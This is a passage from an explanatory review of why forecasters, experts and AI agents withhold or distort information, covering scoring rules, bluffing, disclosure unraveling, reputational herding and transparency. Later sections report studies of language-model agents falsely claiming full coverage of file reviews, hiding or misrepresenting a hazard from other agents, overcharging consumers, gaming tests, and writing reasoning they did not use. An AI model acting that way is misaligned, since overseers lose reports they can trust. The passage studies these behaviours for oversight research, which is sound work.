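Much real research fits neither case. In *The Structure of Signals*, Wellman, Hong and Page (2012) distinguish noisy readings of one quantity from predictions based on different attributes of a thing, such as a car's age and its mileage. Yes-or-no predictions of the second kind are almost never independent given the outcome. Honesty is then no longer guaranteed, though the signals aren't necessarily complements.

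How a supervisor divides up work can affect how soon agents share their findings. Agents that all read the same reports will mostly hold substitutes, so under a market scoring rule they would hurry to say what they found. If the supervisor gives each agent a different part of the file to avoid duplicate reading, the agents are more likely to hold complements, which would give them a reason to wait.

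### Bluffing

*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, an early paper on the subject by Chen, Reeves and colleagues, distinguishes hiding information from lying about it. A bluff is a bet against one's own information, placed to mislead later traders and profit from their mistakes.

Ghoneim and Williamson continue their example to show how bluffing could earn more than waiting. The forecaster who believes 40 per cent first moves the market from 50 to 51, and expects to lose 0.004 by doing so. Her colleague privately believes 70 per cent but adds ten points to whichever month the market favours, so he reports 80. She then moves the forecast to 40 and expects to earn 0.382. Overall, she expects to earn 0.378 by bluffing, about twice the 0.192 she would expect from waiting.

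The colleague is gullible, since a one-point move shifts his forecast by ten points. The traders in Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues' model know that others may bluff and allow for it. A trader who always bet against her information would fool nobody, because the others would infer the opposite of what her bets suggested. Any equilibrium with bluffing must therefore be partly random, with the same bet sometimes honest and sometimes a bluff.

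The proposed remedy is to discount payments, so that the same improvement earns less the later it comes. Waiting and bluffing both depend on later profits, which discounting reduces. The forecast then approaches what it would be if everyone pooled their information. The gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the discount and on how complementary the signals are.

Ghoneim and Williamson go further and look for a rule under which honesty is best whatever the other forecasters do. They find that the ordinary rule guarantees honesty only under three conditions: forecasters move in a fixed order, each moves once and has no other way to influence the rest, and each thinks listening to others won't lower their own expected payment. To remove the need for a fixed order, they pay each forecaster as if they had moved straight after whichever recorded forecast differed most from their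 own, so nobody gains by waiting. To deal with bluffing, they also ask forecasters to report what they believed before hearing from anyone else, and use these private beliefs as the benchmark for other forecasters' payments.

The new rule can cost the sponsor far more than the ordinary rule because payments no longer cancel. If the score deducts the squared error and the opening forecast is 50 per cent, the ordinary rule costs the sponsor at most 0.25, no matter how many people take part. With 20 forecasters, the new rule could cost up to 20, since each might be paid for moving a forecast from completely wrong to completely right. If the score is logarithmic, the sponsor's possible loss under the new rule has no upper limit.

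The last step in their construction also seems to fail. To remove the third condition, it pays each forecaster for whichever of their two reports, the private belief or the final one, scores better. A forecaster with no idea what will happen could put 99 per cent in one report and 1 per cent in the other and score almost perfectly either way. The version without this step avoids the problem but still requires forecasters to believe that listening to others does them no harm.

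### Forecasting tournaments

Most organised forecasting doesn't use a market scoring rule. Platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open score forecasts and rank the forecasters, sometimes with prizes for those at the top. Sempere (2020) argues in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that this gives forecasters a reason to withhold information from one another or share false information, because rivals can use what they learn to climb the ranking.

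To see the size of the incentive, suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, but only Alice has the evidence for this and everyone else forecasts 60 per cent. The Brier score is the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. Alice's expected score is 0.09 and everyone else's is 0.18. If she posts her evidence and they all move to 90 per cent, her expected score stays at 0.09 but theirs falls to match it, so she loses her lead.

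Economists have found the same thing in other contests. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information Sharing in Contests*, study firms competing for a prize, such as in procurement or research. When each firm decides for itself, sharing private information leaves it worse off whatever its rivals do. In some cases, though, firms can sustain an industry-wide agreement to share. Sempere's proposal to pay a group of forecasters for the accuracy of their joint forecast uses the same idea, since each member then gains from informing the others. Metaculus' ordinary competition rules, by contrast, require forecasts to be a participant's own work.

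Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, looked for signs of this behaviour. The ten top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on 0.7 to 60 per cent of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9 per cent. Most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had a blank comment. These figures are consistent with the argument, but equally consistent with forecasters not bothering to comment, because writing comments takes time and earns no points. A comparison with lower-ranked forecasters, or with a contest that had no ranking, would be more informative.

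Better evidence of hoarding comes from one top-ten forecaster, who admitted to commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with money at stake, after realising that "it's better for me not to share". After a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress drew few forecasts in its first round, its organisers required each participant to make at least three comments in later rounds.

A ranking can reward forecasters for keeping quiet even if none of them withholds reasoning deliberately to protect their place. If some share freely and others don't, those who share help the rest overtake them, and the top of the table gradually fills with people who don't share. A client who hires from the top would then tend to get forecasters who are skilled but also less likely to explain their reasoning.

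Sempere also gives a reason to share arguments. Other forecasters will point out the flaws, which can improve the poster's own forecast. This should matter most to people who doubt their reasoning. A forecaster who has found a decisive fact that nobody else knows has little to gain from criticism and a lot to lose by posting, so the comments that forecasters withhold may be the most useful ones.

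A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software behind Good Judgment Open, replied to Sempere that the platform shows people's probabilities even when they don't share their reasons. Anyone who posts a misleading argument must still enter a forecast, and others can see that the two don't match. Sempere and Lawsen make a related point: a blank comment beside a forecast of 100 per cent from someone with a good record suggests private information. Inferring what people know from their forecasts works well when the evidence resembles the two tests, but in the case of the fair coins, everyone can see every forecast and learn nothing from them.

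False evidence can also come from outside a platform. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll by an unknown pollster, Delphi Analytica, that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the next day, then recovered to 70. The pollster denied trying to move the market, and a political scientist who looked into the case thought trolling was the main motive. But anyone who knew about the poll in advance could have profited from it.

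### When rankings distort the forecast itself

Prizes for the top few places can lead forecasters to misreport even their probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knew the true distribution for every question in a five-question tournament with 30 opponents. Honest forecasts put this forecaster in the top three 13.5 per cent of the time, and distorting two of the forecasts raised that to 17.3 per cent. The gain from distorting one question was much smaller in tournaments with about ten questions. But in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues prove that such incentives can persist however many events a contest has, contrary to what forecasters had long assumed.

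Some scoring formulas reward forecasters for reporting a probability they don't believe, even without a ranking. Several platforms averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, and if it doesn't, they make up only a twenty-sixth of it. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster who believes the chance is 10 per cent would maximise their expected score by entering 74 per cent for those two weeks.

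### Tournaments for AI forecasters

Metaculus has also run contests for forecasting bots since 2024, and their rules require disclosure. According to Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, a bot's forecast counts only if the bot posts a rationale with it, but the rationale does not affect the prize. Builders must also supply their code or a description of how the bot works. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, with a prize pool of $58,000, kept both requirements. For one season Metaculus also required builders to complete a survey about their models and methods, and those who ignored it became ineligible for the next season's prizes.

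*Programming Prescience* (2026), an interview study of 15 bot builders, describes a quarterly tournament of this kind in which builders share $50,000 according to their bots' accuracy. To win, bots must post their forecasts and rationales in each question's discussion thread, where rivals can read them. This requirement leads them to share what, by Sempere's argument, competitors would withhold.

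Bots may still have had a reason to wait. In the original series, Metaculus kept each question open for 24 hours, hid the community's forecast and scored only the forecast standing at the close, so a bot gained nothing by forecasting early. If rivals' comments were visible before the close, a bot that forecast in the last hour could have read everyone else's reasoning and given nothing useful in return. The short window limits this, since it leaves little time for anyone to react.

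Human forecasters also write many explanations under some arrangements. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyses 55,463 rationales from tournaments including ACE, a contest run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In ACE's last season, the organisers showed selected rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform, who rated how useful they were. Sharing rationales on another platform is one way to use them without showing them to the writer's direct rivals.

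Requiring a comment doesn't ensure that it will be a good one. Builders who want to protect a method can comply with three vague sentences about base rates, and so can builders who don't care. This makes it hard for a reader of the thread to tell whether a builder is withholding a method or just didn't make an effort.

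## Selective disclosure and when silence counts against an agent

A supervisor who gets an answer without an explanation can still learn something from the omission. If a car seller won't show the service history, buyers tend to assume it is bad, so a seller with a good one will want to show it. Economists have developed this idea into the strongest theoretical reply to the worry that agents will withhold their reasoning. It predicts that, under the right conditions, agents will disclose nearly everything even if nobody rewards or requires it.

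### How silence unravels

Suppose the quality of an agent's work is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The agent knows the quality and can prove it for free. The supervisor can't see the quality, and pays the agent an amount equal to the quality they expect.

If every agent kept quiet, the supervisor would pay 50, and agents with work worth more than 50 would do better to prove its value. Once they do, only work worth less than 50 comes without proof, so the supervisor pays 25 for it. Agents with work worth more than 25 then want to prove its value too. The payment for silence falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on towards zero, until only an agent with worthless work has no reason to speak. Economists call this process unraveling. It doesn't have to happen in rounds, because everyone can work out in advance where it ends.

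Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asks whether the law should force sellers to disclose what they know, as well as forbidding them to lie. He concludes that if buyers can check claims at no cost, even a monopolist who will never see the same customers again will disclose without being forced to. His example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If a seller says only that the box holds at least six apples, it must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

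*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of many facts but can't misreport them. An agent that can prove its quality never has to accept less than its work is worth. A supervisor whose expectations are right on average pays what the work is worth on average. So no agent can get more than its work is worth, because another would have to get less.

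The same logic could expose the programmer whose code recognises the tests and returns the expected values. An honest programmer can show the code working on fresh inputs. If graders came to expect this demonstration, a submission without one would look suspicious, and the cheat would gain nothing by leaving out the awkward comment.

### What the argument takes for granted

Unraveling depends on several conditions:

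- The agent earns more when the supervisor thinks better of its work.
- Proving something costs the agent nothing.
- The supervisor knows that the agent has evidence.
- The supervisor can check what the agent says.
- The supervisor distrusts silence and can take in everything the agent discloses.

A pure outcome reward doesn't depend on the supervisor's opinion, so the supervisor's suspicion of silence gives the agent no reason to explain reasoning it would otherwise neglect to explain. This is true of a forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule and of a model trained only on the answers to mathematics problems. Unraveling becomes relevant when a person or another model grades the work, or when the agent's reward depends on whether the supervisor acts on its report, as it would if the supervisor had committed to ignoring unexplained reports.

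**When proof costs something.** Suppose proving the quality of the work costs the agent 10. An agent with work of quality T nets T − 10 by proving it. If everyone below T keeps quiet, silence pays T/2, the average quality of the silent agents' work. The agent is indifferent when

T − 10 = T/2,

which gives T = 20. Agents above 20 speak, and the rest keep quiet and get 10 each. If proof costs 50 or more, nobody speaks.

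When proof costs 10, silence still strongly suggests poor work. But the agents pay heavily for this, as Smith points out about companies in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Disclosure leaves the average payment at 50, so the cost of proof is a pure loss. Four fifths of agents spend 10 each, which leaves the average agent with 42. Before learning how good its work was, an agent would prefer to make a binding promise never to disclose.

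Adding agents may not help the supervisor either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is costly, agents may reveal less if they expect others to reveal more, and additional agents can leave the supervisor worse off. When concealment is costly, one agent's disclosure can instead encourage others to disclose.

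**When the agent may have nothing to show.** Company managers sometimes withhold news, such as an earnings forecast, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One reason, given in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), is that investors don't know whether the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none.

Suppose 100 agents have proof of their work's quality and another 100 have none, and the supervisor can't tell which are which. Work from the agents without proof averages 50. Of those with proof, the ones below some quality T keep quiet. There are about T of them, and their work averages T/2. The supervisor pays every silent agent the average for the whole silent group, and an agent exactly at T must be indifferent between that payment and T itself:

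(100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T) = T.

The solution is about 41, so an agent with proof that its work is worth 35 says nothing and gets 41.

| Chance that the agent has proof | Quality below which it keeps quiet | Payment for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 49 |
| 50% | 41 | 41 |
| 75% | 33 | 33 |
| 90% | 24 | 24 |
| 99% | 9 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Even if the supervisor is 90 per cent sure that the agent has proof, almost a quarter of the agents that have it will hide it. If the supervisor is 50 per cent sure, silence lowers the payment only from 50 to 41.

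Managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming.

If the supervisor can't check a claim, every agent will claim a quality of 100, and the supervisor will ignore the claims and pay 50. Economists call such claims cheap talk. They can carry some information when the two sides want similar things, but here every agent wants the highest payment it can get.

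Grossman treats a claim without a guarantee as no claim at all. In his example, a doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify, or explain their contribution to the study of ulcers, which might take four years of medical training to follow. A language model's reasoning can also be too long or too technical for the grader to follow. Even a grader who can follow every step can't confirm that those steps produced the answer, so a suspicious supervisor might get legible reasons from an agent without getting faithful ones.

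Grossman suggests that when buyers can't verify quality, sellers can guarantee an outcome buyers will be able to observe, such as whether a car breaks down. A seller who offers less than a full guarantee attracts the same suspicion as one who won't disclose. An outcome reward works a little like such a guarantee, but it covers only the answer, not the reasons for it.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with people playing a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions, which suggests they stayed silent because they expected receivers to be too trusting.

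Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts a salesman has. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one shown.

Suppose an agent runs 20 tests on a product and reports only its three best scores, 95, 90 and 86. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the 17 missing ones probably average about 43, which puts the average for all 20 at about 50. A supervisor who believes the agent ran only three tests will think the average is about 90. Setting the list of tests beforehand would prevent this mistake, because the supervisor would know that 17 results were missing.

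### True facts that mislead

Some researchers deliberately build agents that resemble Milgrom's salesman. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training language-model agents to stay truthful but, where disclosure is optional, to choose what to disclose in the interest of the person they represent. Someone negotiating with such an agent may hear nothing false and still get the wrong idea.

In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) give a numerical example of how a true fact can mislead. A buyer thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance. One fact raises this estimate to 40 per cent, and a second lowers it to 20. In the manufacturer's case, the event might be a late delivery. The first fact could be that the supplier's drivers have voted to strike, and the second that most of the supplier's goods travel by rail.

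The buyer reads what the seller offers and then pays according to how much they expect it to improve their forecast, using the logarithmic score. For the strike alone, the expected gain is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31.

(The units are nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits.) For both facts together, it is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04.

The seller earns about seven times as much by leaving out the railway. Letting the buyer read before paying doesn't fix this, because the strike news looks valuable to a buyer who has read nothing else.

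A more suspicious buyer could avoid being misled. In the full example, the second fact could have gone the other way and raised the chance from 40 to 50 per cent. The seller would then have wanted to include it, because it would have raised the payment to 0.51. A buyer who knew that the seller had checked how the goods travel would therefore take silence as a sign that they go by rail, and put the chance at 20 per cent. The seller gets 0.31 only if the buyer doesn't think to ask or doesn't know whether the seller has checked.

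### Paying for the correction

Instead of relying on the buyer's suspicion, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose paying someone else to supply the missing fact. They start from an earlier design called the Information Bazaar, in which a language model inspects information on a buyer's behalf before deciding whether to buy it. In their recursive inspection protocol, the language model can also go to the market for help with that decision:

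1. The buyer posts a question, and sellers offer information at a price.
2. A language model reads the offers and posts a question of its own, asking which of them are worth buying.
3. Sellers offer information that bears on that choice. Another language model reads these new offers and can ask again, down to a fixed depth.
4. The purchases start at the deepest level. Each level then makes its choice using everything bought at the levels below it, and the buyer makes the final decision using all of it.

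In the strike example, the language model now has a reason to buy the railway news, because it helps the model decide whether the strike news is worth its price.

The protocol has to pass information bought at deeper levels all the way up to the person making the decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why with the example of a person choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Sellers first offer two warnings, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. At the next level, a seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If this fact is used only to decide which warnings to buy, the person ends up eating rice, but if it also reaches them, they can make the best choice and boil the legumes.

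They prove that a perfectly rational buyer who hasn't yet seen any offers would expect to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other that uses only purchased information. The buyer may still have overpaid in hindsight, because some purchases only helped to choose others. They have built a working server and suggest that forecasters could use it to buy evidence relevant to a prediction market's question.

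They consider the protocol unsuitable for training AI models, where producing the information takes substantial resources, so they propose rewarding each message for its marginal value instead. Many copies of a model with the same knowledge take turns adding information, and the evaluator records what decision they would make after each message. When no copy expects to gain by adding more, the evaluator uses all the information received to judge how much each message improved the decision.

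If one copy reports the strike and another adds the railway, the evaluator's final forecast is 20 per cent, and it judges both messages against that figure. Moving the forecast from 10 to 40 per cent then scores −0.05, while moving it back to 20 scores 0.09. The copy that mentioned only the strike would have done better to report both facts and score 0.04. In equilibrium, the first copy sends a message that no other copy can gain by adding to, and the rest stay silent.

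The number of copies has to be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to raise their total reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also concede a more basic problem. Suppose a useful fact points to the right decision, a misleading fact that is easy to produce seems to refute it, and the fact that would settle the matter takes 100 units of resources to produce. If the right decision is worth only 1 unit more than the wrong one, no copy will produce the settling fact, so the first copy won't mention the useful one. They hope to show that the loss from such cases can never exceed the resources needed to defend the right answer, but have not proved it.

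Both schemes also assume the reader updates correctly on what they read. If a clever but mistaken correction convinces a human evaluator and nobody rebuts it, the scheme will reward it.

### Which measurements an agent would reveal

Agents can also influence how others evaluate them. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that knows of a useful measurement that its supervisor doesn't know about. If the agent reveals that the measurement exists, the supervisor can collect it from then on and base payments on it. The agent has to decide whether to reveal it before seeing any particular reading, so it can't disclose only the good ones.

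Suppose a supervisor hires an agent for jobs that are each worth 120 to the supervisor. A job costs the agent anything from 0 to 100, with every cost equally likely, and the agent turns down any job that pays less than it costs. If the supervisor knows nothing about individual jobs, the supervisor does best by offering 60 for every job, and the agent accepts 60 per cent of them. The agent could reveal a measurement that identifies the hardest jobs or one that identifies the easiest.

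| What the supervisor can identify | Prices offered | Agent's average profit | Supervisor's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 for every job | 18 | 36 |
| Jobs that cost more than 80 | 100 for these, 60 for the rest | 20 | 40 |
| Jobs that cost less than 20 | 20 for these, 70 for the rest | 14.5 | 45 |

The agent gains by revealing which jobs are hard, because the supervisor will then pay enough for it to take them on, but it loses by revealing which are easy, because the supervisor will stop overpaying for them. In this example, the supervisor would benefit most from the measurement that the agent would rather hide. Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally, under certain conditions on costs and prices. Their example is a university that willingly tells a government funder how many low-income students it admits, but not how much it expects from private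 donors.

Sometimes the agent does best by revealing a measurement with random noise added. This can benefit both sides when the agent would otherwise conceal the measurement, because the supervisor gets some information and the agent keeps part of its profit on easy jobs.

Suspicion doesn't help the supervisor here, because they don't know there is anything to ask about. Wang and colleagues note that AI companies help design evaluations of their own systems. These companies may well know of revealing tests that no regulator has thought of.

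### Knowing that the agent had something to say

A supervisor most needs to know what an AI agent could have said in order to learn anything from its silence. Supervisors can find this out more easily than a car buyer can find out what the seller knows, because software can record every file an agent opens and every command it runs.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used such records to check agents' accounts of their own work in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, 774 of 1,140 reviews were incomplete. The agent admitted the gap in 20 per cent of the incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27 per cent, and falsely claimed to have covered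 everything in 53 per cent.

A user without the records would learn very little when an agent didn't mention a gap. Before reading the report, the user would put the chance that the review was incomplete at 68 per cent. If the report admitted no gap, the chance would still be 63 per cent. With the records, the user could see which files the agent had skipped and would know that it had a gap to admit.

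Records show what an agent read but not what it noticed. If a report leaves out a security flaw in a file the agent opened, the agent may have withheld the flaw or missed it. Like Dye's investors, the supervisor can't tell whether the agent had anything to report. Asking the agent whether it found anything that counts against its conclusion won't settle which happened, but an agent that did notice the flaw must then disclose it or lie.

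An experiment with language models suggests that agents may be less likely to conceal information when others know that someone has it. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four agents in a game where each chose one of four rooms. Three rooms held food, which was worth more to an agent that didn't have to share it, and the fourth was a "death room" that cost points. Only one agent knew which room that was, and the others didn't know that anyone had been told. The informed agent withheld the information or misled the others in 73 per cent of 392 runs. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew, without saying which one, this behaviour fell sharply in six of the eight models they tested. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model.

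This fits the theory, because silence is riskier when others know that someone has the answer. But the extra sentence may also have hinted to the informed agent that the researchers expected it to share, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The other agents also couldn't verify the warnings they received. Those that challenged an honest warning entered the death room twice as often as those that didn't, so a suspicious supervisor also needs a way to check what agents report.

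## How concern for reputation changes what experts reveal

A supervisor who can't check a report immediately can often compare it with what happens later. Over many reports, the agent builds a track record. If the supervisor uses that record to decide whom to hire or believe, each report affects the agent's future income.

Concern for reputation can encourage disclosure. A seller who gains $100 by hiding a fault, but earns $20 on each later order, loses overall if the buyer finds out and cancels more than five orders. But a supervisor also uses an agent's record to guess how able or unbiased it is. An agent that cares about that guess has a reason to say what an able or unbiased expert would probably say, even if its own evidence supports a different conclusion. Tournament rankings can also distort forecasts, but concern for reputation can do so without a contest.

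### Copying the previous expert

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that managers sometimes copy each other's investments and ignore good private information because they care about their reputation for ability in the labour market. According to *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), the key assumption is that able managers see parts of the same truth while poor ones see unrelated noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of ability, and managers who fail together share the blame.

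Suppose two experts say in turn whether a supplier will deliver on time. Each is equally likely to be able or poor, and neither knows which. An able expert's evidence points the right way 90 per cent of the time, and a poor expert's does so 50 per cent of the time. If both experts are able, they see the same evidence. The first says "on time", but the second's evidence points to "late". If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second expert still has no reason to think one more likely than the other.

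If the second expert honestly says "late", the supervisor knows that at least one of them is poor. Once the outcome is known, the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the second expert is able will average 33 per cent. If the second expert instead copies the first and the supervisor takes the report at face value, the estimate will average 50 per cent.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on the earlier paper, shows that experts usually herd even if able experts don't share evidence. Without shared evidence, the second expert in this example does equally well by being honest or copying, but only because the starting odds are even. If the chance of on-time delivery starts at 60 per cent, the first expert's favourable report raises it to 78 per cent, and the second expert's contrary evidence only brings it back to 60.

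| Experts' evidence | Starting chance of "on time" | Second expert's average reputation if honest | If copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by able experts | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Independent | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Independent | 60% | 36% | 45% |

In the last case, "on time" is also the second expert's best guess, so copying isn't exactly a lie, but it tells the supervisor nothing new. Every later expert is in the same position and copies too, so the supervisor could hear from ten experts and still have the evidence of only one. Asking the second expert for evidence as well as a prediction doesn't fix this, because admitting to evidence of a delay hurts the expert's reputation as much as saying "late".

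Experts who know enough about their own ability may not herd. Some of the less able ones may even contradict the previous expert to look able, even when the balance of the evidence favors agreeing. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* also predicts that experts with a high reputation will copy less, because their reputation gives them confidence in their own evidence and protects them if things go badly.

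### Shading a forecast towards what people expect

Reputation also affects experts who speak alone. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert whom others judge by comparing the expert's report with what happened. They find that the expert typically doesn't want to report truthfully and can credibly convey only part of what he or she knows.

Suppose deliveries usually take 10 days, but an expert has evidence that, taken alone, points to 14. Because that evidence is about as reliable as past experience, the expert's best forecast is 12. A supervisor who expects honesty and hears "12" will infer that the evidence pointed to 14, and will later judge the expert by how close 14 was to the actual delivery time. The expert expects the delivery to take about 12 days, so would rather the supervisor thought the evidence pointed to 12. The expert can create that impression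 by reporting 11.

A proper scoring rule would have rewarded the honest forecast of 12. But a reputation is the supervisor's opinion of the expert, and the supervisor can't commit to a formula for forming that opinion that rewards honesty.

Once the supervisor allows for shading, they can learn little from the exact number. In *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages, so an expert can convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. Here, the expert could report only "later than usual" or "earlier than usual".

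Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported truthfully more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed the reports were truthful. Participants also behaved in some ways the standard theory doesn't predict.

### Withholding advice that looks biased

The expert in Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects a bias.

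Suppose half of all advisers secretly work for a rival supplier and always tell the manufacturer to switch. Honest advisers recommend switching only when it is right, which is half the time. If the manufacturer hears "switch", it puts the chance that the adviser is honest at one third, but if it hears "stay", it is certain the adviser is honest. An honest adviser who knows that switching is right, but who expects to advise on a much bigger decision next year, may therefore say "stay". Even if the manufacturer later found out that switching was right, it couldn't tell that the adviser had lied, because biased advisers never say "stay" and honest ones can make mistakes.

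Morris shows that if advisers care enough about their reputation, their advice conveys nothing. In the repeated version of the model, the honest adviser wants a good reputation only so that the decision maker will listen to good advice later. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find that in some circumstances concern for reputation instead leads unbiased experts to deliberately take an unpopular position.

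### When watching the decision makes it worse

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that extra information about an agent can hurt the supervisor when the agent wants to look able, although it never does in the standard theory of hidden effort. In his model, seeing the results of a decision helps the supervisor, but seeing the decision itself can make the agent ignore useful information.

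His main example can be told as a story about a buyer who must choose between an old and a new supplier, each equally likely to be the better one. The buyer is equally likely to be good or bad at the job and doesn't know which. A good buyer always recognises when the new supplier is better, but only guesses when the old one is. A bad buyer always guesses. The buyer wants the supervisor to think they are good at the job.

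Suppose first that the supervisor learns only whether the choice was right. Buyers who follow their evidence are right five times in eight. A right choice raises the chance that the buyer is good to 60 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it to 33 per cent. (Prat's manuscript gives 40 per cent for the second figure, but Bayes' rule gives 33.) The buyer therefore does best by following the evidence, because that gives the best chance of being right.

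Now let the supervisor see which supplier the buyer chose. If buyers still followed their evidence, the supervisor would reason as follows.

| Choice | Result | Chance that the buyer is good |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | Right | 67% |
| New supplier | Wrong | 50% |
| Old supplier | Right | 50% |
| Old supplier | Wrong | 0% |

Choosing the old supplier when the new one was better proves that the buyer is bad, since a good buyer never makes that mistake. A buyer whose evidence favours the old supplier believes that it is the better one with a probability of two thirds. Choosing it gives an expected reputation of

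2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 0% = 33%,

while choosing the new supplier gives

2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 67% = 56%.

Buyers therefore never benefit from choosing the old supplier, so they all pick the new one. The share of right choices falls from five eighths to a half. The supervisor was observing the buyers to find out which ones are good, but learns nothing about this.

Showing the supervisor the decision does no harm if neither choice makes the buyer look much better than the other. In this example, that would require good buyers to recognise the old supplier's advantage at least 75 per cent of the time, instead of guessing. Buyers would then follow their evidence even when the supervisor could see their decision, and the supervisor would learn more about them.

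A promise not to look is hard to keep, because the supervisor always gains by looking once the buyer has chosen. Prat points out that the temptation is strongest when looking does the most damage.

He also finds that a supervisor who can see results more reliably can safely see more decisions, because fear of failure stops agents from bluffing. Showing decisions is riskiest when results arrive late or never. This fits freedom-of-information laws that keep internal advice secret until the government has acted on it. It also fits an older finding that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although pension investors discuss strategy with their managers while most mutual fund investors look only at returns. Other differences between the two kinds of fund could explain that gap, though.

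*Costly transparency* shows that seeing results may also leave the supervisor worse off if one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose a reviewer sees a 30 per cent chance of a serious flaw in some software. Releasing flawed software would cost $100,000 and a delay would cost $10,000, so the supervisor should delay. But a reviewer who wants to be right will say that the software is fine, because it probably is.

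### Inspecting reasoning as well as answers

A supervisor who reads an AI agent's reasoning as well as checking its answer is in some ways like Prat's supervisor, who looks at the decision. Suppose graders believe that strong models use algebra for a certain kind of problem, but a model can solve one of these problems more reliably by trying a few numbers. If its reward depends on looking capable, the model could switch to algebra and be right less often, which is the harm Prat describes.

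An AI agent could also solve a problem by trying numbers and then write down algebra it didn't use. The answer would still be correct, but the written reasoning would no longer be faithful. The buyer in Prat's model can't do this, because a buyer can't purchase from one supplier while appearing to have purchased from another. Checking answers discourages an agent from actually switching to algebra because it looks better, but not from misreporting the method it used. Visible results therefore give less protection for written reasoning than they do in Prat's model.

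In Prat's model, the harm comes from the agent's concern about what the supervisor will conclude. A developer can avoid putting direct pressure on an AI's reasoning by recording it but keeping it out of the reward. But a developer who reads something alarming will want to act on it, and some of the pressure returns if they discard versions of the AI whose reasoning looks bad.

Prat's model also leaves out the need to detect cheating. The supervisor in the model wants good decisions and able agents, while the supervisor of an AI agent may read its reasoning to catch cheating that the answer wouldn't reveal. The AI agent's supervisor would therefore lose more by not looking than Prat's supervisor does.

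### Dishonest experts who keep their customers

Two 2026 experiments put language-model agents in markets where sellers know more than buyers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), four experts compete to fix four consumers' problems, as mechanics or doctors might. The experts and consumers are all agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each consumer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts can tell which. An expert can provide a cheap treatment, which costs the expert $2 and solves only small problems, or an expensive one, which costs $6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth $10 to the consumer, and staying out of the market pays $1.60.

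In one-off markets without rules, experts who had no special instructions or were told to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Consumers stayed away from both groups. When the rules made experts liable for solving the problem, a solution was guaranteed and every consumer took part, but these experts still overcharged for small problems.

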